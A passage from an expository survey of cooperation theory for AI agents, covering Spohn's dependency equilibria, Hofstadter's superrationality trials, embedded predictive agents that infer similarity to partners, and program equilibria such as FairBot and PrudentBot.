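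Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, apply Roemer's idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent estimates how good each action is and updates the estimate only when all the agents take the same action, so it learns what an action is worth if everybody takes it. These agents cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and up to 200 of them shared a simulated fishery without exhausting it. Agents using an older algorithm, Friend-Q, assume that the others will do whatever helps them most. They defect because each expects the others to cooperate while it defects, so optimism about others does not produce superrational behaviour. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their own agents are vulnerable to defectors.

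### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted a theory of rational choice that would lead to cooperation without assuming that the players are alike. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) starts from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of actions and allows one player's action to be evidence about the other's. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given what taking it implies about the other player.

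Spohn's example has the same payoffs as the cap game. Suppose that Bill and Rose both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two outcomes where only one cooperates has probability 1/8. Rose then cooperates three times in four when Bill cooperates and one time in four when he defects, so he averages 1.5 either way. The same is true for Rose, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Certain cooperation by both and certain defection by both are also dependency equilibria. No dependency equilibrium in this game is better for either player than mutual cooperation.

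Spohn accepts the conclusion of the argument from similarity but finds the argument "too quick", because two players who both defect are also acting alike. His own theory only partly solves this problem. It shows that cooperation can be rational in a one-shot game, but mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so players need a further reason to settle on the best equilibrium. In Kundu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a similarity above one half rules out mutual defection.

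### Correlation without influence

Causal decision theorists can accept this mathematics and still defect. Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents come from the same training run, and their choices nearly always match. The match has a common cause in the past, and nothing Bill's agent does now can change that cause or the other agent's move. Defecting therefore still earns Bill 1 more than cooperating would. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends Hofstadter presented with the dilemma, lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but he defected because his choice would not affect anybody else's. On this view, cooperating because it is evidence that the partner will cooperate is like giving up smoking because it is evidence of healthy arteries, in a hypothetical case where smoking does no harm.

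An evidentialist replies that the causal theorist is comparing the wrong outcomes. Defection earns 1 more if the partner's move stays the same, but an agent that knows it is facing a near-copy should not expect its partner to make the same move whether it cooperates or defects. Dominance reasoning is reliable only if an agent's choice gives it no evidence about its partner's move. Evidentialists can also point out that pairs of evidential agents get 2 each, while pairs of causal agents get 1 each.

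The causal theorist can reply that each causal agent did as well as it could, since its partner defected and cooperating would have earned it 0. The evidential agents had cooperating partners, so each passed up 3 by not defecting. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the dispute between the two theories to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick, and it has continued since. Kundu and colleagues do not expect to settle it, and they present the similarity equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models decide.

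Spohn hoped to defend cooperation in terms that a causal theorist could accept. He proposes including the players' own states of mind in the model as the common cause of what they do. Players can then keep their decisions entangled and cooperate, or break the entanglement and defect. For two copies of a program, the common cause is the code they share. But if an agent is free to break the entanglement, a causal theorist will ask why it shouldn't do so and collect the extra point, and Spohn only sketches his answer. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, develops the mathematics and keeps the assumption that neither choice causes the other.

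This dispute matters less to a developer who supplies both agents than to separate developers whose agents are similar, or to an agent that must decide for itself how to treat an unfamiliar partner.

### Players in different positions

The argument also assumes that the agents face the same problem. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent face different problems, even if the same model runs both, because their options and goals differ. *Superrational types* (2018) proves that every symmetric game has a superrational outcome, but its definition of such an outcome does not extend to asymmetric games, where two players' actions may share a name but have very different consequences for each of them.

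Roemer handles players who differ by changing the question they ask. Fishers with different skills can each ask whether they would like everyone to change their fishing time by the same percentage, such as 5%. If nobody would like any such change, and each fisher keeps their own catch, the outcome is efficient. But if a group of hunters divides its catch equally, asking about percentages no longer leads to an efficient outcome, and the hunters should instead ask whether they would like everyone to work the same number of extra hours. Agents would therefore have to agree on the right question before they could rely on one another's answers. Roemer doubts that people naturally reason in either way. He recommends these rules to planners, who would need to know everyone's preferences to apply them.

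Ghislain Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium does not rely on symmetry. The players discard every outcome that gives someone less than they could guarantee themselves, then repeat the process with the outcomes that remain. In the cap game, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so they discard the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperation guarantees 2, so they also discard mutual defection, leaving mutual cooperation. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) criticises this method for requiring players to be known to be rational in every possible world, which is implausible for agents with limited reasoning power. Fourny also defines it only for games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The extended abstract of *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) suggests that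 Kantian equilibrium may have no general version that is useful in practice.

Dependency equilibria do not require symmetry either, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends them to players with private information. In that setting, any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for some players and harms none is a dependency equilibrium. There may be many such outcomes, and different players may prefer different ones. For example, a buyer and a seller who reason similarly still have to bargain, because the similarity does not determine the price.

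### Games that reward acting differently

Even in a symmetric game, doing the same thing can be a mistake. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two jobs, and they earn something only if both jobs get done. If they reason in the same way and reach a definite answer, they pick the same job and earn nothing. Their best common strategy is for each to toss its own coin, which succeeds half the time. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) argue that, for this reason, Roemer's theory works poorly when efficient cooperation requires a division of labour.

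Hofstadter's telegram puzzle has the same structure. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram, but only if exactly one person does. Replying is free, and the twenty may not contact one another. Self-interested players have nothing to lose by replying, so all twenty reply and no one wins. Superrational players also win nothing if they all reply or all stay silent.

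Superrational players would each reply with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly one person replies is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is highest at *p* = 1/20. Each player should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it shows one chosen number. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is a little under 2%. A player whose roll fails may feel they have nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answers that such a player never really decided to follow the die, and if all twenty thought this way, they would face the original problem again. Copies of an AI agent would also need separate sources of randomness, or they would all roll the same number.

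The prize still goes to waste 62% of the time, while agreeing beforehand that one named person will reply would secure it every time. Roemer notes that random choice can also be worthwhile in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a lone defector in the cap game earned 6 points instead of 3, two players who cooperated with probability 2/3 would each expect 7/3 points, compared with 2 if both always cooperated.

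### Hofstadter's trials with people

In 1983 Hofstadter tested his argument on twenty friends. Each of them chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. If both players in a pair cooperated, they received $3 each, and if both defected, they received $1 each. If only one defected, the defector received $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected. The defectors earned $43 each and the six cooperators $15 each. Any one cooperator would have earned $39 by defecting instead.

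Some cooperators had what Hofstadter thought were the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh defected, but he came closer to the superrational argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group, but his prediction did not account for other players taking this last step too.

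The trial is weak evidence against superrationality as a theory, because Hofstadter's letter did not stress that all the players were rational and knew this about one another. He later wished it had. The trial is better evidence that an agent should not assume its partners are superrational. In another one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre cite, 28% of participants cooperated, close to the 30% among Hofstadter's friends.

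Similarity can even make cooperation less stable. In a puzzle by Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, twenty people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the choices are independent, holding back has the higher expected payoff only when each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to hold back too. A player who feels a slight doubt should expect similar players to feel it too, which is a reason for more doubt. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and feared that cleverer players would be more prone to it.

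Hofstadter then offered readers of *Scientific American* a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about it. On that assumption, each should have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and entered once if a chosen number came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Thirty-three asked for a million entries and fourteen for a googolplex, a number too long to write out in full, so the prize was practically zero. Another 1,133 asked for one entry each, and many of them congratulated themselves on cooperating, but those 1,133 entries alone would have reduced the prize to less than $900.

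## Agents that predict their own choices

A superrational agent needs a reason to think that its partner decides as it does. Hofstadter assumed this similarity between his players, and the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues represents it as a number fixed in advance. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google argue that some AI agents could infer it for themselves, because of how foundation models work. A foundation model, such as an LLM, learns from a large body of data to predict what comes next in a sequence. When the model acts as an agent, the sequence contains its own actions and observations, so the same model predicts both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, their November 2025 paper, works out how an ideal agent of this kind would play games.

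### Decoupled and embedded agents

Classical game theory assumes what the Google team calls a decoupled agent, which models a world that does not contain it. The agent revises its hypotheses about its environment, including the other players, when it observes something. It treats its own actions as interventions from outside, so deciding to cooperate gives it no evidence about what the other players are doing at that moment.

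An embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, including its own behaviour. It does not know which universe it is in or which program it is running, so its own action is evidence about both. Suppose a hypothesis λ has weight *w*(λ) and gives action *a* the probability λ(*a*). When the agent considers *a*, it multiplies each *w*(λ) by λ(*a*), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to predict what its partner will do. A decoupled agent predicts its partner's action without this reweighting.

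The embedded agent therefore follows evidential decision theory, but it also has some of the appeal of functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent has to work out what would happen if its program returned a different output, and nobody has yet precisely defined that mathematically for a deterministic program. An embedded agent can avoid this problem because it is uncertain what its program will return, so it still considers some universes where it cooperates possible.

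### How considering cooperation becomes evidence

Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents play the cap game repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so each round is in effect a one-shot game. Bill's agent considers two hypotheses. Under "we run alike", both agents run the same deterministic program and always make the same move. Under "we are independent", their programs are unrelated. The agent gives "we run alike" a probability of 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it also thinks that an unknown program is equally likely to cooperate or defect in any round.

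Before the first round, the hypothesis "we run alike" contributes 0.15 to the probability that both agents cooperate and 0.15 to the probability that both defect. The hypothesis "we are independent" contributes 0.175 to each of the four outcomes. The total probability is therefore 0.325 each for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and 0.175 for each mixed outcome.

When Bill's agent considers "I cooperate", it sets aside every universe in which it defects. In the universes that remain, Rose's agent cooperates with a total probability of 0.325 and defects with a total probability of 0.175, which rescale to 65% and 35%. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2 × 0.65, or 1.3. When Bill's agent considers "I defect", Rose's agent has only a 35% chance of cooperating, so the expected payoff is 3 × 0.35 + 0.65, or 1.7. Bill's agent defects because that payoff is higher. Its prediction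 about Rose's agent depends on which of its own moves it is considering, even though neither agent's move affects the other's in any universe on its list.

Rose's agent has the same beliefs, so it defects as well. The probability that both would defect was one half if the agents run alike and one quarter if they are independent, so seeing both defect doubles the odds that they run alike, from 3:7 to 6:7. Each further match doubles the odds again. If *p* is the current probability that the agents run alike, the expected payoff is 1 + *p* for cooperating and 2 − *p* for defecting.

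| Round | Probability of "we run alike" | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.70 | defect |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.54 | defect |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 1.37 | cooperate |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.23 | cooperate |

The agents switch once *p* exceeds one half, and they cooperate from then on. Nobody told them that they were copies.

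*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the general condition and an example, which is simplified here. Let α be the initial probability of "we run alike", and let *m* be the probability, judged in advance, that a program would defect in every round so far against a partner that also defects. The agents start to cooperate when α exceeds *m*/(1 + *m*). In the table, *m* is 1 before the first round, then 1/2, then 1/4, so the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/5. Agents with an α of 0.3 therefore start to cooperate in the third round.

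But matching moves are weak evidence if most programs would have made them anyway. Suppose Bill's agent thinks that half of all programs defect forever against a defector. Then *m* never falls below one half, and the threshold never falls below one third. With an α of 0.3, the same two copies defect in every round, and nothing they observe gives them enough reason to stop. So whether embedded agents cooperate depends on their initial beliefs.

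The example also shows how such an agent would treat a stranger. If Rose's agent defects in the third round while Bill's cooperates, Bill's agent gets 0 and learns that the two programs differ. It then sets *p* to zero and defects from then on. This protects it from repeated exploitation, but it would react the same way to a near-copy that made one different move by accident. An agent that expects to meet near-copies would need hypotheses about partial similarity, which the framework allows but this example leaves out.

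Like the Google team's agents, the agent in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) infers from behaviour whether a partner is like itself, and it cooperates with partners it judges to be alike. Cooperation emerged when such agents evolved in simulation. In that work, being alike means having similar goals, whereas an embedded agent can use any resemblance between its program and its partner's.

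### Subjective embedded equilibrium and embedded equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the cap game, so the Google team needed another equilibrium concept to describe how these agents behave. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent has a strategy and a predictive model. The strategy has the highest expected payoff according to the agent's own model, which treats the agent's actions as evidence, and the model's predictions match what the agents actually do.

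The definition has to handle actions that an agent is certain not to take. If Bill's agent is certain to cooperate, the probability that Rose's agent defects given that Bill's defects is zero divided by zero. The solution is to start with a small amount of uncertainty and let it shrink toward zero. Suppose Bill's agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. However small ε is, defecting would imply that Rose's agent defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. If both agents reason this way, both cooperate, as they predicted, and mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

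A different doubt would undo it. If Bill's agent assigned probability ε to an outcome in which it defects and Rose's agent cooperates, defecting would appear to be worth 3. As long as both agents cooperate, they can't learn from experience which doubt is correct.

An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom. All the agents know one another's strategies and share a probability distribution over the universes that could have existed, which they use to judge any move that nobody makes. The distribution can reflect a fact of nature, such as kinship between animals, or a designer's decision to have an agent play against copies of itself. If it includes only universes in which the two agents match, mutual cooperation in the cap game is an embedded equilibrium. If the agents are independent under the distribution, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, including mutual defection.

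Causal and evidential theorists therefore disagree about whether this distribution should hold Rose's move fixed. The mathematics does not settle the question, and the Google team argues on other grounds that the move should not be held fixed. In its view, treating an action as an intervention makes sense for an agent outside the system it is modelling, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of that system, so holding the partner's move fixed discards information.

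### Convergence and the grain of truth

The main theorem concerns agents that play the same game forever, see every move and always choose the action with the best prospects according to their models. Each model must assign nonzero probability to every possible history. It must also have a "grain of truth", which means that it assigns nonzero probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself. Then, for any margin of error, the agents are very likely to be within that margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium after some finite time. If they all started with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer proved the corresponding result in 1993 for decoupled agents, which approach a Nash equilibrium.

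A grain of truth is hard to obtain because Bill's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the program Rose's agent is running, and that program depends on what Rose's agent believes about Bill's. If Bill's designer adds the missing program to the list, Bill's agent may behave differently, Rose's agent may respond with a new program, and the list is incomplete again. The Google team proves that a solution exists. It defines a predictor that can answer questions about universes in which the agents consult that same predictor, so its answers take their mutual predictions into account. But no computer can run this predictor, and all the agents have to share it.

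The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and outside simple repeated games it constrains their behavior very little. When agents observe only part of their environment and have to learn the rewards of their actions, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent convinced that doing anything other than defecting leads to disaster will always defect, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Embedded agents may be especially prone to this problem, because they can treat their own departure from defection as a sign that they live in a bad universe. Deliberate experimentation can correct such a belief, though random experiments can be dangerous when some mistakes are irreversible.

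Decoupled agents can also learn to cooperate in this wider setting if they give enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies whatever they do. Such an agent cooperates at the same threshold for α, but it falsely believes that its own cooperation causes its partner to cooperate. The Google team's case for embedded agents over decoupled ones depends partly on which starting beliefs are easier to justify.

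### Simple hypotheses and similar agents

Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, and a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than a universe with two different agents. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Any particular pair of copies therefore gets far more weight than any particular pair of unrelated agents.

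*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a general version of this claim. It measures the similarity between an agent and its environment by comparing their joint probability with the product of their separate probabilities. If these probabilities are always equal, the agent's actions give no information about its partner, and an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's weights never have this property, whichever programming language one uses to measure length, and that some agent-environment pairs are arbitrarily similar.

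The argument from simplicity, which the Google team gives as a reason for a large α, doesn't establish that α is large enough. Each pairing of an agent with a different partner has less weight than a pairing with its own copy, but there are vastly more such pairings, which makes up for much of the difference. Favouring simplicity also gives more weight to the program "always defect", which is about as short as a program can be. That raises *m*, and with it the threshold that α has to pass. Occam's razor does guarantee that an agent will take the possibility of similar partners seriously, which a decoupled agent never does.

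### Experiments with planning agents

Some real systems behave as the theory predicts. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) put foundation-model agents into stylised social dilemmas and had them plan optimally. A planning agent uses its model to predict what would follow from each action and takes the one with the best predicted outcome, instead of just producing the action the model considers most likely. The agents consistently converged to stable cooperation in dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to similarity inference, the process in the worked example above.

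Reward and punishment can also explain cooperation that develops over time. The folk theorem allows self-interested players to cooperate when they expect to meet again, so an experiment favours similarity inference only to the extent that it rules out reward and punishment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, an overlapping Google team (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained sequence-predicting agents against a varied pool of partners. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, and the agents came to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The team's explanation is that each agent learned to adapt to its partner during play, which left it open to extortion, and that two agents that could each extort the other ended up cooperating. Agents built on predictive models can thus reach cooperation without treating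 their own choices as evidence.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* offers better support for similarity inference. The study directly varied the link between two players' choices and covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Controlled experiments traced the models' apparent special treatment of copies to an inference that a copy's choices would correlate with their own. When the other player's choices were correlated with theirs, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. An embedded agent would behave the same way, because a shared identity matters to it only as evidence about what its partner will do.

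### How far the theory fits deployed agents

Embedded agents partly resemble foundation models. Both predict actions and observations with one model. Both also work with conditional probabilities (how likely one thing is given another), and foundation models don't easily represent an intervention from outside. The Google team gives this as one of two reasons for building its theory on evidential decision theory. The other is that evidential decision theory opens up new ways to cooperate. That may be a good reason to design agents this way, but it isn't evidence that existing models work this way. A planner could use the same predictive model, hold its partner's move fixed, and defect.

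Deployed agents also go through further training, typically reinforcement learning that starts from the predictive model, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. This method assumes that actions rewarded in the past will be rewarded again. That assumption fails when the other agents are learning too, and in social dilemmas the method often leads to poor results. After such training, a model might still predict that its copy will match its choice but have learned to defect anyway, because nothing requires it to use that prediction when it chooses.

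The ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly, over one unbroken lifetime of experience, whereas foundation models learn from separate batches of data and then adapt to each conversation. Researchers do not yet know how to make this kind of learning reliably approximate the ideal, and the Google team expects any practical version to lack a grain of truth. The team also proves that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach their best strategy even with a grain of truth. The written reasoning that many LLMs produce before they act could serve as planning, but none of the convergence proofs cover it.

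Researchers have built small-scale approximations. HyperAI, a website that summarises research papers, describes agents that use one learned network both to model the world and to suggest actions, then improve on those suggestions by planning. The network has an internal state of only 128 numbers and is tiny compared with an LLM, so its behaviour demonstrates the method more than it shows how commercial agents would behave.

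The theory is consistent with the defection that Tewolde and colleagues saw when LLMs played one-shot games, since the agents in the worked example also defect until they have seen enough matching moves. But the theory allows either defection or cooperation depending on an agent's starting belief, and nobody has measured that belief in these models, so it gives designers little to rely on.

The limited evidence about those beliefs is not reassuring. Kundu and colleagues found that LLMs differ drastically in how they respond to information about similarity and, when asked to judge, systematically rate themselves as highly similar to other models. An embedded agent that overrates similarity will cooperate too soon. For example, if it starts with *p* at 0.6, it cooperates in the first round of the cap game, before seeing its partner move.

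## The case for cooperating only after checking the other agent

An agent that overrates its similarity to a partner risks cooperating with a defector. Some researchers therefore propose that agents cooperate only when they can verify that the partner will cooperate too. People can rarely verify this about one another, but a program can read another program's code before acting.

Suppose Bill and Rose each write a program to play the cap game for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only their own program. Preston McAfee described such a game in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

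Causal and evidential theorists can agree in this game because Bill's choice now affects Rose's. Her program reads his and may defect if his does. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that the people who submit the programs face an ordinary strategic problem, so nobody has to settle how an agent should reason about its own copy. However, the programs must be binding. Once Rose's program has verified that Bill's will cooperate, it could earn 3 by defecting, so cooperation depends on the program following its code.

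In the podcast interview *49* (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If Bill and Rose both submit it, each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. A pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

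This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the text of the programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Both also defect if one program says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect". Developers who work separately would have to agree on every character. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. A developer could add a list of approved partners, but somebody would have to vet each one in advance.

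The same trick can also enforce unfair outcomes. Bill and Rose could both submit a program that has Rose always cooperate and Bill cooperate 60% of the time, and that defects against any other program. Bill then averages 2.4 and Rose 1.2, which is still more than the 1 she would get by submitting something else. Any outcome that gives both players at least 1 can be an equilibrium this way, so program games, like repeated games, have the problem of choosing among equilibria.

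### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot is a sturdier program that checks what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

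FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because the proof is easy. Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots also cooperate with each other. This result is harder to predict because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. That looks like an endless regress, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

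The proof uses a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can prove P. A consistent system can't prove this condition for every statement. Proving it for a false statement such as 0 = 1 would amount to proving that the system never proves 0 = 1, and hence that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

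The argument for two FairBots goes as follows.

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose P is provable. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on what the two programs' code says, so Peano arithmetic can prove it. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
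5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots don't have to be copies of each other to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in different formal systems if these have enough in common. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that limit the length of the proofs they search still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

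In the interview, Filan compares FairBot to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer's choice of prophecy matters. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects seems more cooperative than FairBot, but by the same argument two copies of it defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when this program meets FairBot, it cooperates and gets 0, while FairBot defects and gets 3. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects. The proof assistant Lean has checked this result.

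### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to fix this, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

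The second proof needs a slightly stronger system. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will find no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, so PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It adds this assumption as an extra axiom for the second proof. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

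Barasz and colleagues argue that people exploit unconditional cooperators all the time, even though doing so may seem mean. A cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse is, in a sense, cooperating with its host, yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure that an agent should defect against every apparent CooperateBot. In a contest between strategic programmers, an opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that exploited the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code.

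### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run the opponent's code and copy what it does, which requires no formal logic. But two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability ε that the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

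When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each simulation above it then copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average, and a smaller ε makes it longer. The program works like tit for tat, except that the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

Because the simulating program cooperates without checking with probability ε, a defector can gain slightly from it. With ε at 0.1, DefectBot earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the simulating program earns 0.9. In general, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε. When ε is at most one half, this is no more than the 2 available from cooperating, so two simulating programs form a program equilibrium.

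| Program's own payoff | Against its copy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulating program, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Rival developers may choose different ways of checking, so it matters whether these programs cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate in every pairing, provided PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

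Simulation gets harder with more players. If each program has to simulate two opponents, every run starts two more, and new simulations start faster than old ones end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by giving all the simulations the same list of random numbers, so every branch stops at the same depth. The results are much cleaner when the actual players also share such a list, which a central party would have to supply.

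### Cooperation from a noisy measure of difference

All these programs need access to the opponent's code. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents can cooperate using only a single number, a noisy measure of how different their policies are. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action. A mediator might provide the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

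Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents each see a number and cooperate if it is no higher than their own threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and differs for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, so neither agent ever sees a number above 1 and both always cooperate.

Now suppose Bill lowers his agent's threshold to 3/4, which creates a gap of 1/4. His agent cooperates only if the noise is at most 1/2, so it cooperates half the time. Rose's agent cooperates if the noise is at most 3/4, so it cooperates three quarters of the time. Bill gets 2 whenever Rose's agent cooperates, plus 1 whenever his own defects. His average is 2 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 2, the same as before, so he has no reason to change. Raising the threshold doesn't help him either, because the gap makes Rose's agent defect more often while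 his own still always cooperates.

The cap game is the borderline case. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use as their main illustration, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and lone defection gives the defector 4. Bill would average 3 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.75 after lowering his threshold, less than the 3 he started with. The result depends on how strongly Rose's agent responds. Its cooperation falls half as much as that of Bill's agent, and one half is also the similarity that Kundu and colleagues' model requires for cooperation in the cap game.

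Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which both agents have thresholds of zero or less and always defect. If the noise follows a bell curve, then in equilibrium the two agents in the cap game must share a threshold no higher than the most likely noise value, so neither can cooperate more than half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff they can secure against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference, which can be as simple as a single bit, makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single number can therefore support every outcome that full access to code can, including unequal ones. A second theorem rules out the unequal outcomes under conditions that a natural measure might meet. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for copies, and allow an agent to look very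 different from its partner while playing almost any strategy. In symmetric games like the cap game, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, which neither reading code nor playing repeatedly guarantees.

The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way, by having two networks take turns learning the best reply to each other in a more complex one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. In 26 runs with randomly initialised networks, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself, where it learned to cooperate, and against random networks, where it learned to defect. Of these runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over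 all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than half of the possible gain over mutual defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. So networks can learn these equilibria, but only with preparation, and they quickly lost some of their cooperation once they started adapting to each other.

### Open-source games between language models

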